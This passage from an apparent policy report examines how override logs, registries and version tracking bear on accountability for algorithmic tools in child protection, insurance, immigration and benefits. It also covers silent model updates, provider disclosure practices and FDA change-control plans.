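Few experiments have tested an algorithm on professionals making real decisions with serious consequences. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports one that covered 4,681 cases at a county child-protection service in Colorado. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could also look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child entering foster care within two years. The teams did not have to look at the score or use it, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

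Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by hospital records, which do not depend on the algorithm or on what the social workers thought. Children in families for whom the score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups, so the improvement came from choosing different families to investigate. Gaps in harm between racial, ethnic and income groups, and between girls and boys, were about half as large when the score was available, but these reductions were not statistically significant.

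The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since investigations did not increase among children with high scores. Grimon and Mills infer from notes the teams typed during their discussions that the tool drew attention to things it did not measure, such as family structure and recent changes at home. Workers may have spent less effort searching for a family's history and more interpreting the new report in light of it.

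The trial compared people alone with people who had the tool. It could not include a group in which the tool decided alone, because that would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated a range for how well the tool would have done alone, since they faced the same selective-label problem as the bail researchers. They conclude that teams with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone, and that forcing teams to investigate every family above a certain score would not have helped. These conclusions are less secure than the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups.

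Still, it contrasts with the bail study, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm. Like the hotline staff in Allegheny County, the social workers had more information than the judges, and they had to discuss each case with colleagues. Explaining a view in person to four other people may be a more demanding form of accountability than typing a reason into a text box, but the trial did not test this, since teams in both groups discussed their cases.

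The trial tested the tool, not a log. Teams wrote notes on each family whether or not they had the score, so any effect of note-taking was the same in both groups. The results support giving these workers the algorithm and leaving them free to depart from it. They do not show what would have happened if workers had been required to give a written reason each time they departed from it. The incentive model gives reason to worry that such a rule would have discouraged the judgement that made the teams effective.

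### Testing the log itself

None of these studies randomly assigned an override log to users of a deployed AI system and measured whether anyone became more accountable. None compared requiring reasons for overrides with requiring them for acceptances or for both. Claims about the effect of override logs therefore rest on analogies with doctors following a simple rule, students in simulators, and judges under political pressure.

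The effect on decisions would not be hard to test. The benefits agency could randomly assign caseworkers to give no reasons, reasons for overrides only, or reasons for every decision, and compare how each group handled planted claims, some with incorrect recommendations and some with correct ones. Without the correct ones, a rule that made caseworkers reject every recommendation would look like a success. If caseworkers who gave no reasons caught 30% of the errors and another group caught 40%, the agency would need roughly 350 planted claims with errors per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because each caseworker would decide several. Running the test for a year would show whether the effect wore off.

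Measuring accountability would take a different experiment. Ombudsmen and legislators question agencies far more often than they question individual caseworkers, so researchers would have to assign logs to whole offices or agencies. They would then count how often an outside body asked for the records, criticised a decision or obtained a remedy. Chappidi and colleagues' survey suggests that such events are rare, so a trial with a few dozen offices could easily record too few to compare.

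## Case reports: what happened when records were used

Until someone runs such a trial, we have to rely on a few documented cases of what outsiders did with an organisation's records. The cases involve health insurers, immigration authorities, job centres and companies testing self-driving cars. The important details in each are what was recorded, who obtained it, what they learned from it and what happened next. It is hard to tell what effect the records had, because several of these organisations were already facing complaints when the records came out.

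### Seconds per denial at Cigna

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a system called PXDX to check claims for tests and treatments that patients have already had. The software compares each procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it, and sends claims that don't match to a company doctor to reject. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

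Every month Cigna sent these doctors a spreadsheet showing how many PXDX cases each had handled. Two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records for early 2022. The records showed that over two months the doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor had rejected 121,000, which at the average speed would have taken about 40 hours, or one working week of the two months.

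Time spent is usually weak evidence of a decision's quality, but an average of 1.2 seconds is much stronger evidence because nobody can open and read a patient's file that quickly. Former employees also told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records, and one former doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds.

None of this proves that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PXDX, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but said the system merely identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. According to an internal presentation, Cigna had been paying every claim for a nerve damage test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could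 cost a few hundred dollars, so careful review would have cost more than it saved, and the alternative to using PXDX was probably to keep paying the claims without review.

When claims are denied quickly, patients are left to find the mistakes, and Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The reviewer worked from van Terheyden's medical record, so the spreadsheet did not contribute to the reversal.

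The spreadsheet's figures also cover only denials, according to former Cigna doctors, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved. An auditor could not use the spreadsheet to calculate an override rate or tell whether any doctor had ever disagreed with the software.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, that its doctors do not reject claims without examining them, and that the review comes after treatment, so nobody is denied care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

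A spreadsheet that managers used to track their doctors' speed led outsiders to question Cigna itself. According to ProPublica, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for corporate documents, joining state and federal regulators who were already examining whether the practice was legal. The Hospitalist, a trade publication for hospital doctors, reports that two members of Cigna health plans sued in federal court in California, alleging that Cigna failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna was still fighting a case over PXDX in September 2026, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

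### Departures from the prediction at naviHealth

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home care for several insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database and predicts how many days the patient will need to stay. A case manager then decides whether to request more care or recommend that payment stop. A physician reviewer makes the final decision, so a case manager who asks for a longer stay than predicted can only propose an override.

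Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set a target for these departures. In 2022 case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. In 2023 the target became less than 1%. NaviHealth calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, together they could stay no more than 101.

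The 2023 calculation included "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. Suppose each of the ten patients has a projected stay of ten days, and one goes back to hospital after two. The other nine can then stay for a combined 99 days instead of their projected 90, and the case manager still meets the target. A patient who deteriorated early would improve the case manager's figures, and one who needed an extra fortnight of antibiotics would worsen them. The percentage alone does not show whether there was a good reason for departing from the prediction.

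In the incentive model, the extra blame k applies only to overrides that turn out to be wrong. NaviHealth's target counted every additional day, including days the patient needed, so for a case manager who expects trouble for missing it, the target works more like the fixed burden c. With L = 10, a burden of 8 would raise the threshold for overriding to 0.90. A burden of 12 would raise it to 1.10, so the case manager would follow the prediction even when certain that it was wrong.

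Former employees described pressure of about that strength. They told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her case does not show that the company would fire someone for missing the target alone.

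The evidence that case managers were tracked against the 1% target is stronger than the evidence that they were punished for missing it. An internal presentation broke down their results by month, but the accounts of discipline come from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth said that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so, and that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson described the target as one of several performance measures, based on company-wide data, and said that when someone missed it, supervisors looked into why.

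The physician reviewers should have been a safeguard against case managers following the prediction too closely. But in 2021, employees complained internally that one reviewer kept rejecting their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of such complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document in a case.

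Some patients won their cases individually. The algorithm predicted that Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, would need 15 days in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying soon after the 15 days, and she stayed for nearly three months at a cost of almost $40,000. A judge decided that UnitedHealthcare should pay in full because it had given no good reason to refuse care to a patient who was still "a safety risk". As with van Terheyden, the ruling was based on the patient's condition, not on a record of how the insurer reached its decision. A lawyer who represents such patients said she often finds the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint.

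The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is based on successful appeals. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, traces the figure to a lawsuit alleging that about 90% of challenged denials were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 20 of every 10,000 patients refused payment would appeal and 18 would win. The other 9,980 may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal.

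### What the court made UnitedHealth hand over

That lawsuit, the *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al Complaint* (2023), was filed in federal court in Minnesota on the day STAT published its story about the 1% target. It cites STAT's earlier reporting and alleges that naviHealth disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the algorithm's projections, whether or not the patient needed more care.

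The judge dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the court must decide whether the company broke that promise by using AI. For the contract claims, the algorithm's accuracy matters less than who made the decisions, which a good override log would help establish.

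The plaintiffs have not had to rely on leaks since the court began ordering disclosure. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. The records go back to November 2017 because the court wanted the plaintiffs to be able to compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after July 2019, when the company says it began using nH Predict.

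The company must also hand over documents from its internal AI Review Board about the oversight of nH Predict, and identify the board's members. This could help the plaintiffs investigate the people who approved and supervised the tool, not just the case managers. But UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the algorithm's source code, rules or data, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to the claim that the company broke its promise about who makes coverage decisions. The court also refused to order disclosure of every naviHealth employee's disciplinary record.

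If managers punished staff for departing from the prediction, the records those managers kept could support the patients' case against UnitedHealth. They could help the company instead if they show that supervisors accepted good reasons for longer stays. The court has not decided which is true, and the March order left UnitedHealth's central defence, that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, for later.

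The court has not yet decided the case, which is led by the estate of Gene Lokken, a patient who died before it began. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after the complaint.

Regulators moved faster, but not in response to the leaked documents. Medicare officials told insurers in April 2023 that, from 2024, they must base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and not on an algorithm that ignores them. Officials had proposed the rules the previous December, three months before STAT's first story and almost a year before it revealed the 1% target. Ross and Herman report that providers had already been complaining about denials across the industry. When STAT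 asked about the 1% target for its November story, the Medicare agency said it was looking into the allegations and might take action. It added that insurers could not end this kind of care based only on an algorithm's prediction.

### An immigration tool with a one-way reason field

Outsiders obtained a description of the UK Home Office's rules for human review of one tool's recommendations, but no data on how officials applied them. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year making freedom-of-information requests and complained to the Information Commissioner's Office before the Home Office released training materials and other documents. The materials refer to deportations, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens remain in Britain.

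Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain their decision when they reject one of IPIC's recommendations, but not when they accept one. The incentive model predicts that a caseworker under this rule will sometimes accept a recommendation that is probably wrong. Privacy International fears the same result, especially where officials face targets and a backlog.

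Officials also have longer to reverse their rejection of a recommendation than their acceptance of one. Privacy International sees this as another push towards acceptance, but it could also make officials more willing to reject a recommendation, because they have time to correct a mistake. Even so, the final record could contain fewer rejections than officials originally made. To find out, an auditor would need a dated history of every change, though any log is weak evidence if the system it monitors can alter it.

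The disclosed rules justify asking for the override log, but they do not show how often officials reject a recommendation or whether they are right to. The request is worthwhile because an official who accepts a recommendation based on an incorrect record could take action against the wrong person. Privacy International says that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

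The Home Office refused to say exactly which decisions IPIC makes recommendations about, arguing that migrants could use the information to game the system. Privacy International replied that knowing what a tool recommends does not reveal how it reaches the recommendation. In a freedom-of-information case about IPIC, the ICO decided that the Home Office was right to withhold the remaining passages under an exemption for immigration controls.

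Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* also went to the ICO, but by a different route. On 18 August 2025 the group challenged the lawfulness of the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data through IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring. This route may be more promising for accountability, because the ICO can demand information from the Home Office that the public has no right to see. It also makes up for the limits of individual appeals. Migrants can hardly complain about the tool's part in their case if, as Privacy International says, the Home Office does not tell them that it exists.

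### Polish job centres that rarely changed the result

Campaigners in Poland had an override rate, which the Home Office papers lacked. From 2014, job centres there used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The clerk conducting the interview could change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, investigated the system through freedom-of-information requests and reported that clerks changed fewer than 1% of the results.

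The figure alone could not show whether the profiles were accurate or the clerks were failing to check them. Panoptykon's research suggested the clerks were not checking, because they were short of time, worried about how their supervisors would react and tended to regard the computer's result as objective. But without an independent assessment of a sample of jobseekers, nobody could tell how many of the unchanged profiles were wrong.

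Poland's human rights commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year. This is the clearest of these cases in which a forum ended the use of a system, but the override rate did not decide the ruling. The tribunal objected that the government had set out the use of people's data in a ministerial regulation when the constitution required an act of parliament. That objection would have applied even if clerks had changed half the profiles. Panoptykon's figure may have helped persuade people that the scheme was worth challenging.

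### Drivers taking over from self-driving cars

California made a kind of override record public by law. Companies testing self-driving cars with a human driver on board had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles a yearly report of "disengagements". The department published the reports, but the numbers were hard to interpret.

The testing rules behind these figures counted cases where the car switched off its self-driving mode because it had detected a failure and cases where the driver took control because safety required it. The first kind is not an override, since no person rejected anything. The rules did not require counting takeovers made to end a test or change the route.

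Each company therefore had to judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Google replayed some of its drivers' takeovers in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. This is a sensible way to learn from an override, and it resembles the independent second decisions that an auditor could use at the benefits agency. However, the published figure then depends on the company's own simulator and its threshold for counting a takeover as necessary.

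Suppose two companies each record 200 driver takeovers in 100,000 miles. The first reports all 200, a rate of one every 500 miles. The second replays them, concludes that only 20 were necessary for safety, and reports one every 5,000 miles, though the two companies' cars could be identical. Rates would also differ if one company tested on quiet suburban roads and the other in the middle of San Francisco.

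Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. Leading developers had an interest in objecting to the comparison, but they were right that it was misleading. A ranking could even have rewarded a company whose drivers hesitated to take over. The reports gave the public a record and a regular occasion to ask questions, but they could not show whose drivers or cars were safer.

### Did the federal inventory end the Hurricane Score?

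A more favourable case for registries comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose Hurricane Score estimated the risk that a person under immigration supervision would abscond. Das and colleagues used the tool's entry in the federal AI inventory to trace how the department's answer about appeals changed. The tool attracted press attention, and DHS listed it as retired in a July 2026 update.

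This is the sequence supporters of AI registers hope for, in which an agency discloses a tool, reporters examine it, and the agency stops using it. But agencies also retire software because a contract ends, a newer model replaces it or staff find it unhelpful, and the inventory would record the retirement the same way whatever the reason. Even if the press coverage did influence DHS, reporters may have learned about the tool from officials, lawyers or the people it scored rather than from the inventory.

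Crediting the inventory would require evidence for each step, such as a reporter who first found the tool there, or an internal message in which officials discussed the coverage before deciding to retire the tool. It would also help to know whether, at about the same time, DHS retired similar tools that had received no coverage. Without such evidence, the retirement is consistent with accountability but does not demonstrate it. If officers now use another tool in place of the score, little may have changed for the people they supervise.

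### Which cases come to light

The Cigna and naviHealth stories began with confidential documents, and the details of IPIC came out only after a year of requests. Cases that emerge this way are a poor guide to how often organisations misuse their records, because the news seldom covers an ombudsman who reads a log and finds the decisions sound. Suppose 100 organisations keep override logs, ten of them have serious problems, and insiders leak the records of five of those ten. Every case the public hears about will be a bad one, although 90 of the organisations have no serious problems.

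Looking only at cases where records existed also hides some of the worst organisations. If Cigna had not recorded how many claims its doctors handled and how quickly, ProPublica could still have quoted former employees, but the company could have dismissed them as a few disgruntled people. An insurer that reads about these cases might improve its reviews, or it might stop measuring how long they take, unless a law requires it to keep doing so.

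## Keeping registries current when models change

Even an organisation that keeps every record the law requires can have records of a system it no longer uses. The benefits agency's public entry still listed version 3.1 after caseworkers had moved to version 3.2. The agency built that update itself, so its developers knew about it. But when an organisation rents a model from another company, the model can change without anyone at the organisation knowing.

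### Where a deployed system can change

Suppose the agency adds a rented language model to its tool. The model summarizes the payslips and letters that claimants upload, and the classifier uses the summaries to score claims. The name "Claim Review Flag" would stay accurate through every change in this table.

| Part | What it does | A change that could alter recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers learned in training that determine the model's output | The provider retrains the model, and its summaries mention gaps in income more often |
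| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions with every request | The agency asks for shorter summaries, which leave out claimants' explanations |
| Filter | Blocks some inputs or outputs | The provider starts blocking letters that mention violence, so some claims have no summary |
| Retrieval | Finds documents for the model to consult | The agency adds new benefit rules but forgets to remove the old ones |
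| Tools | Let the model operate other software | The model gains access to a payroll database |
| Routing | Chooses which model handles a request | The provider sends short documents to a cheaper model |

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) class changes to the weights as model-layer changes and the other five kinds of change as system-layer changes. They add a surface layer for cases such as a provider's chatbot behaving differently from the version it sells to developers. In their view, current rules focus mainly on the model layer, although many changes happen elsewhere.

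A version number solves the problem only if someone updates it whenever any part changes. Suppose the agency updated it only after retraining its own classifier. If each of the six parts in the table had two possible settings, one version number could cover 64 different systems.

Providers also sell some of these parts as a bundle. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company released healthcare configurations in November 2026 that combine a model with software for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources. New documents in that index could change a configuration's answers without changing its name.

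### Snapshots, aliases and hashes

A snapshot is a version of a model that does not change after release, while an alias can point to different snapshots over time. Often the name alone doesn't show which one it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall describe Anthropic's newer naming scheme correctly in one passage but use claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in another.

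Anthropic keeps the weights of a model snapshot fixed, but it can change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that selects the model's words. It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

In September 2026, OpenAI made a larger change without renaming the models. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a fault that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the benefits agency had been using GPT-6 Luna to read scanned payslips, its log would have shown the same model name before and after the fix. But OpenAI published the date, so the agency could have marked the change in its log.

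An alias can cover much bigger differences. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind the name deepseek-chat in the nineteen months from May 2024 to December 2025, all listed in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). The March 2025 release raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. DeepSeek announced each release with a version and a date, so none was a silent update, meaning a change in behaviour that the provider has not disclosed and tied to a named version and date. But a register entry that gave only "deepseek-chat" would not have shown which of the ten models the organisation was using.

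Even a model name with a version number can end up referring to a different model. In September 2026 DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily sent requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" to V4.1 Flash, so that customers' software would keep working. An organisation that had recorded V4 Flash in its registry was now using V4.1 Flash.

Content hashes avoid this ambiguity. A content hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and changing any part of the file will almost certainly produce a different string. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by its hash and keeps older ones available. An auditor who notes the hash during a test can later check whether Replicate is serving the same version. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other provider or host in their sample. But a hash covers only the files it was computed from, so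 the agency would still need to hash its own prompts and rule documents.

### What model providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The 29 questions covered topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers are more useful than the total, which combines very different things.

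| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Documents changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, partially |
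| Lets an outsider tie the served model to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 illustrates the last row. It gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not identify which snapshot OpenAI tested. If the benefits agency copied those results into its register entry, it could not show that they applied to the model it was using.

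Anthropic came closest, because it reported testing the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions. Customers also have to trust that the model answering their requests is the one Anthropic tested.

The study scored seven model-hosting companies on four criteria. Six met three of them, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it stores each model's weights, which can affect the model's behaviour. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same OpenAI model can respond differently depending on which service a customer uses. A useful registry entry therefore names the host as well as the model.

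One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked the evidence behind each score but did not score independently, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals. The study is also inconsistent about how many providers document behaviour changes, with four in the text and three in the score. Its zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting them. They measured only what outsiders can see, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal records.

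Customers may not be allowed to fill these gaps with their own tests. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses so broadly that the restriction might cover benchmarking. Cohere earned the highest percentage of its available points, but its terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking.

### When one override rate covers two models

If a model changes partway through a reporting period, the override rate for the whole period may not describe either version. This could happen, for example, if the benefits agency's caseworkers decide 10,000 claims in a quarter and the tool changes halfway through.

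| Version | Decisions | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| New | 5,000 | 550 | 11% |
| Both | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |

A manager who saw only the 8% would not know that the rate had more than doubled. With this many decisions, the difference is far too large to be chance. The new version may make more mistakes, caseworkers may trust it less than the old one, or the claims may have become harder at about the same time. The agency could have ruled out the last explanation by running both versions side by side for a few weeks and randomly assigning claims to them.

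The overall override rate can also change when one version starts handling a larger share of claims, even if caseworkers override each version at the same rate as before. For example, the overall rate would rise to 9.8% if the new version handled 8,000 of the next 10,000 claims.

Tests of caseworkers' judgement also go out of date. Planted claims might show that caseworkers catch most of the old version's mistakes, but the new version may make different mistakes that are harder to spot. An auditor can tell which version was in use if the log records it or the provider has published the date of the change. After a silent update, the auditor can't tell, because there is neither a version number nor a date.

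### What each remedy costs

No single method catches every kind of change. The main options have different blind spots and costs.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review | Changes that staff know or ask about | Changes between reviews | Staff time |
| Automatic updates from deployment software | New versions that the organisation releases | Changes made by a supplier | Connecting the systems |
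| Scanning networks and purchase records | AI services that staff use without approval | New AI features in approved software | False alarms, and monitoring of staff |
| Supplier notice | Changes that the supplier reports | Changes it overlooks or considers too small | Higher prices, and staff to test each change |
| Pinned versions | Prevents changes to the weights, for a time | Changes to filters and other parts | Keeping old faults, and forced moves when the model retires |
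| A fixed set of test cases | Changes in behaviour, whatever the cause | Behaviour that the cases do not cover | Writing, running and renewing the cases |

The US federal inventory is updated yearly, which is too slow for some rented models. If an agency had recorded the exact model behind deepseek-chat on 17 May 2024, its entry would have been wrong six weeks later. By 17 May 2025, DeepSeek had replaced the model five times.

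An automatic update that changes the version number in a public registry entry should also mark the existing test results as out of date until somebody repeats the tests. For example, when the benefits agency's developers released version 3.2, their engineering model registry could have sent the new number to the public entry the same day. Without that warning, readers would have seen "Version 3.2" beside a statement about yearly error checks, and might have assumed that someone had checked version 3.2.

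According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI plans to shut down the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. After that, auditors generally won't be able to rerun a decision that relied on it, though OpenAI may offer some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model. Pinning a system to one model version therefore keeps it stable while it is in use, but does not preserve the evidence for later appeals.

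**Supplier notice.** In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, drafted a contract clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the clause would have required suppliers to offer the old and new versions of a model side by side before withdrawing the old one, for 30 days after a major change and 15 days after a minor one. It would also have required suppliers to give 30 days' written notice before adding or materially changing a service provider.

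Access to both versions is more useful than a notice alone, because the agency can run both on the same claims. If it received 200 claims a day, it could compare the versions on 3,000 claims in 15 days, count how often they disagreed, and have specialists review a sample of the disagreements. But an agency with nobody to do this testing would learn little more than the date of the change.

Industry objected to the March draft, and GSA published a revised version in June for public comment, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision adds protections for suppliers, such as an exception for trade secrets in the documentation they must provide. That may make suppliers more willing to sign, but it could also keep auditors from getting the technical details they need.

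### Deciding which changes count

If suppliers must report every "material" change, they get to decide what is material. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the term with three kinds of trigger, each with a different duty:

- **Capability triggers** apply when a model's abilities shift beyond a set threshold, its refusals change significantly, or it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must then evaluate it again in full.
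- **Drift triggers** apply when answers to a large set of fixed prompts change by more than a set amount. The provider must update its documentation.
- **Component triggers** apply when the provider changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

If the provider of the benefits agency's language model added a filter, the component trigger would require disclosure even if the filter seemed harmless. If the filter then blocked many more letters from claimants, the capability trigger would also require a new evaluation.

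Outsiders can often check for drift without the provider's help. The benefits agency could run the same 200 invented claims through its tool every morning and record any changes in the recommendations. If the tool is a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, even one different recommendation would suggest that the tool had changed. A language model's wording can vary even when nothing has changed, so the agency would need to know how much variation is normal.

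Some newer models make this test harder. Customers cannot adjust the setting that controls how much GPT-6 Astra's answers vary, or see the probabilities it assigns to possible words. Researchers have used such probabilities to detect hidden changes. Some terms of service restrict benchmarking, so Abraham and Bucknall also propose legal protection for auditors and researchers who test in good faith.

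They acknowledge several problems with the triggers. Any numerical threshold involves a judgement about which behaviours matter, and theirs are only illustrative. Providers could also tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour changed on other prompts. Changing the test prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would make this harder but would not prevent it. Providers are likely to oppose the proposal because it would increase their costs and expose them to more audits.

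A provider might reasonably object to publishing the details of a filter that people are trying to evade. It could still publish the date and general nature of each change and share the exact rules only with auditors. That would be enough for the benefits agency to know where to divide its override log.

### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a more developed system for handling updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

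1. The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The **modification protocol** sets out how it will develop, test and release each change, including the results the new version must achieve.
3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. A significant change that is outside the plan or does not follow the protocol will probably need new authorisation. The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

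The guidance also recommends that a device's labelling say that the device has a plan, describe the changes made under it, and explain how the manufacturer will inform users, for example through a version history. The FDA's authorisation letter cites the plan by its title and version number. An auditor can therefore compare the changes the manufacturer planned with the changes it made.

In 2026, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* described an update made this way to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The paper also reports that the developers did not use any patient's data in more than one stage of training and testing, and that before release they checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

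The FDA can enforce these plans, which makes them more than documentation. The guidance itself is not binding, but a device that departs from its authorised plan would generally violate federal law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. In Bovens's terms, the manufacturer is an actor that may face consequences from a forum, the FDA. A company that silently changes a language model used to summarise benefit claims usually faces no comparable enforcement.

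Few manufacturers have used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Some of the other devices may have had no updates planned, so the lack of a plan does not necessarily mean that the manufacturer neglected a duty.

The plans work best for changes that a manufacturer can predict. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses adding such plans to EU medical device law, points out that developers of innovative systems often cannot say in advance what they will need to change. It adds that the cost of reassessment already leads many manufacturers to sell fixed models. A fixed model is easy to record, but it can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. The registry entry would then name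 the right version but give an outdated accuracy figure.

Regulators may also fail to notice when a model's performance gradually declines. According to *AEGIS*, such a decline does not count as a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning.

The EU AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider described the change during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A vague description could allow nearly any update, while a very precise one might cover too few updates to be worth writing.

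The benefits agency could write its own plan for retraining the classifier twice a year on recent claims. The plan might require the new version to make no more errors than the old one, overall or in any age group, and send any other kind of change back to the team that set the risk tier. But if the same director wrote the plan, approved it and judged the results, no one outside the agency would hold it to the plan. To resemble the FDA's arrangement, the plan would need an outside auditor to approve it, or at least to check the test results.

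### AI that arrives inside other software

An agency can acquire AI without deciding to buy any, because a supplier can add it to software the agency already uses. If the caseworkers' word processor gained a feature for summarising letters, the agency wouldn't go through the purchasing process that normally leads to a registry entry.

US purchasing rules have repeatedly left out much of the AI embedded in common commercial products. *OMB Issues AI Acquisition Guidance*, published by NCMA, an association for contract managers, says the government's 2024 guidance excluded such products, including word processors and navigation software. The June 2026 revision of GSA's clause has a similar exclusion and covers only contracts in which a language model processes government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

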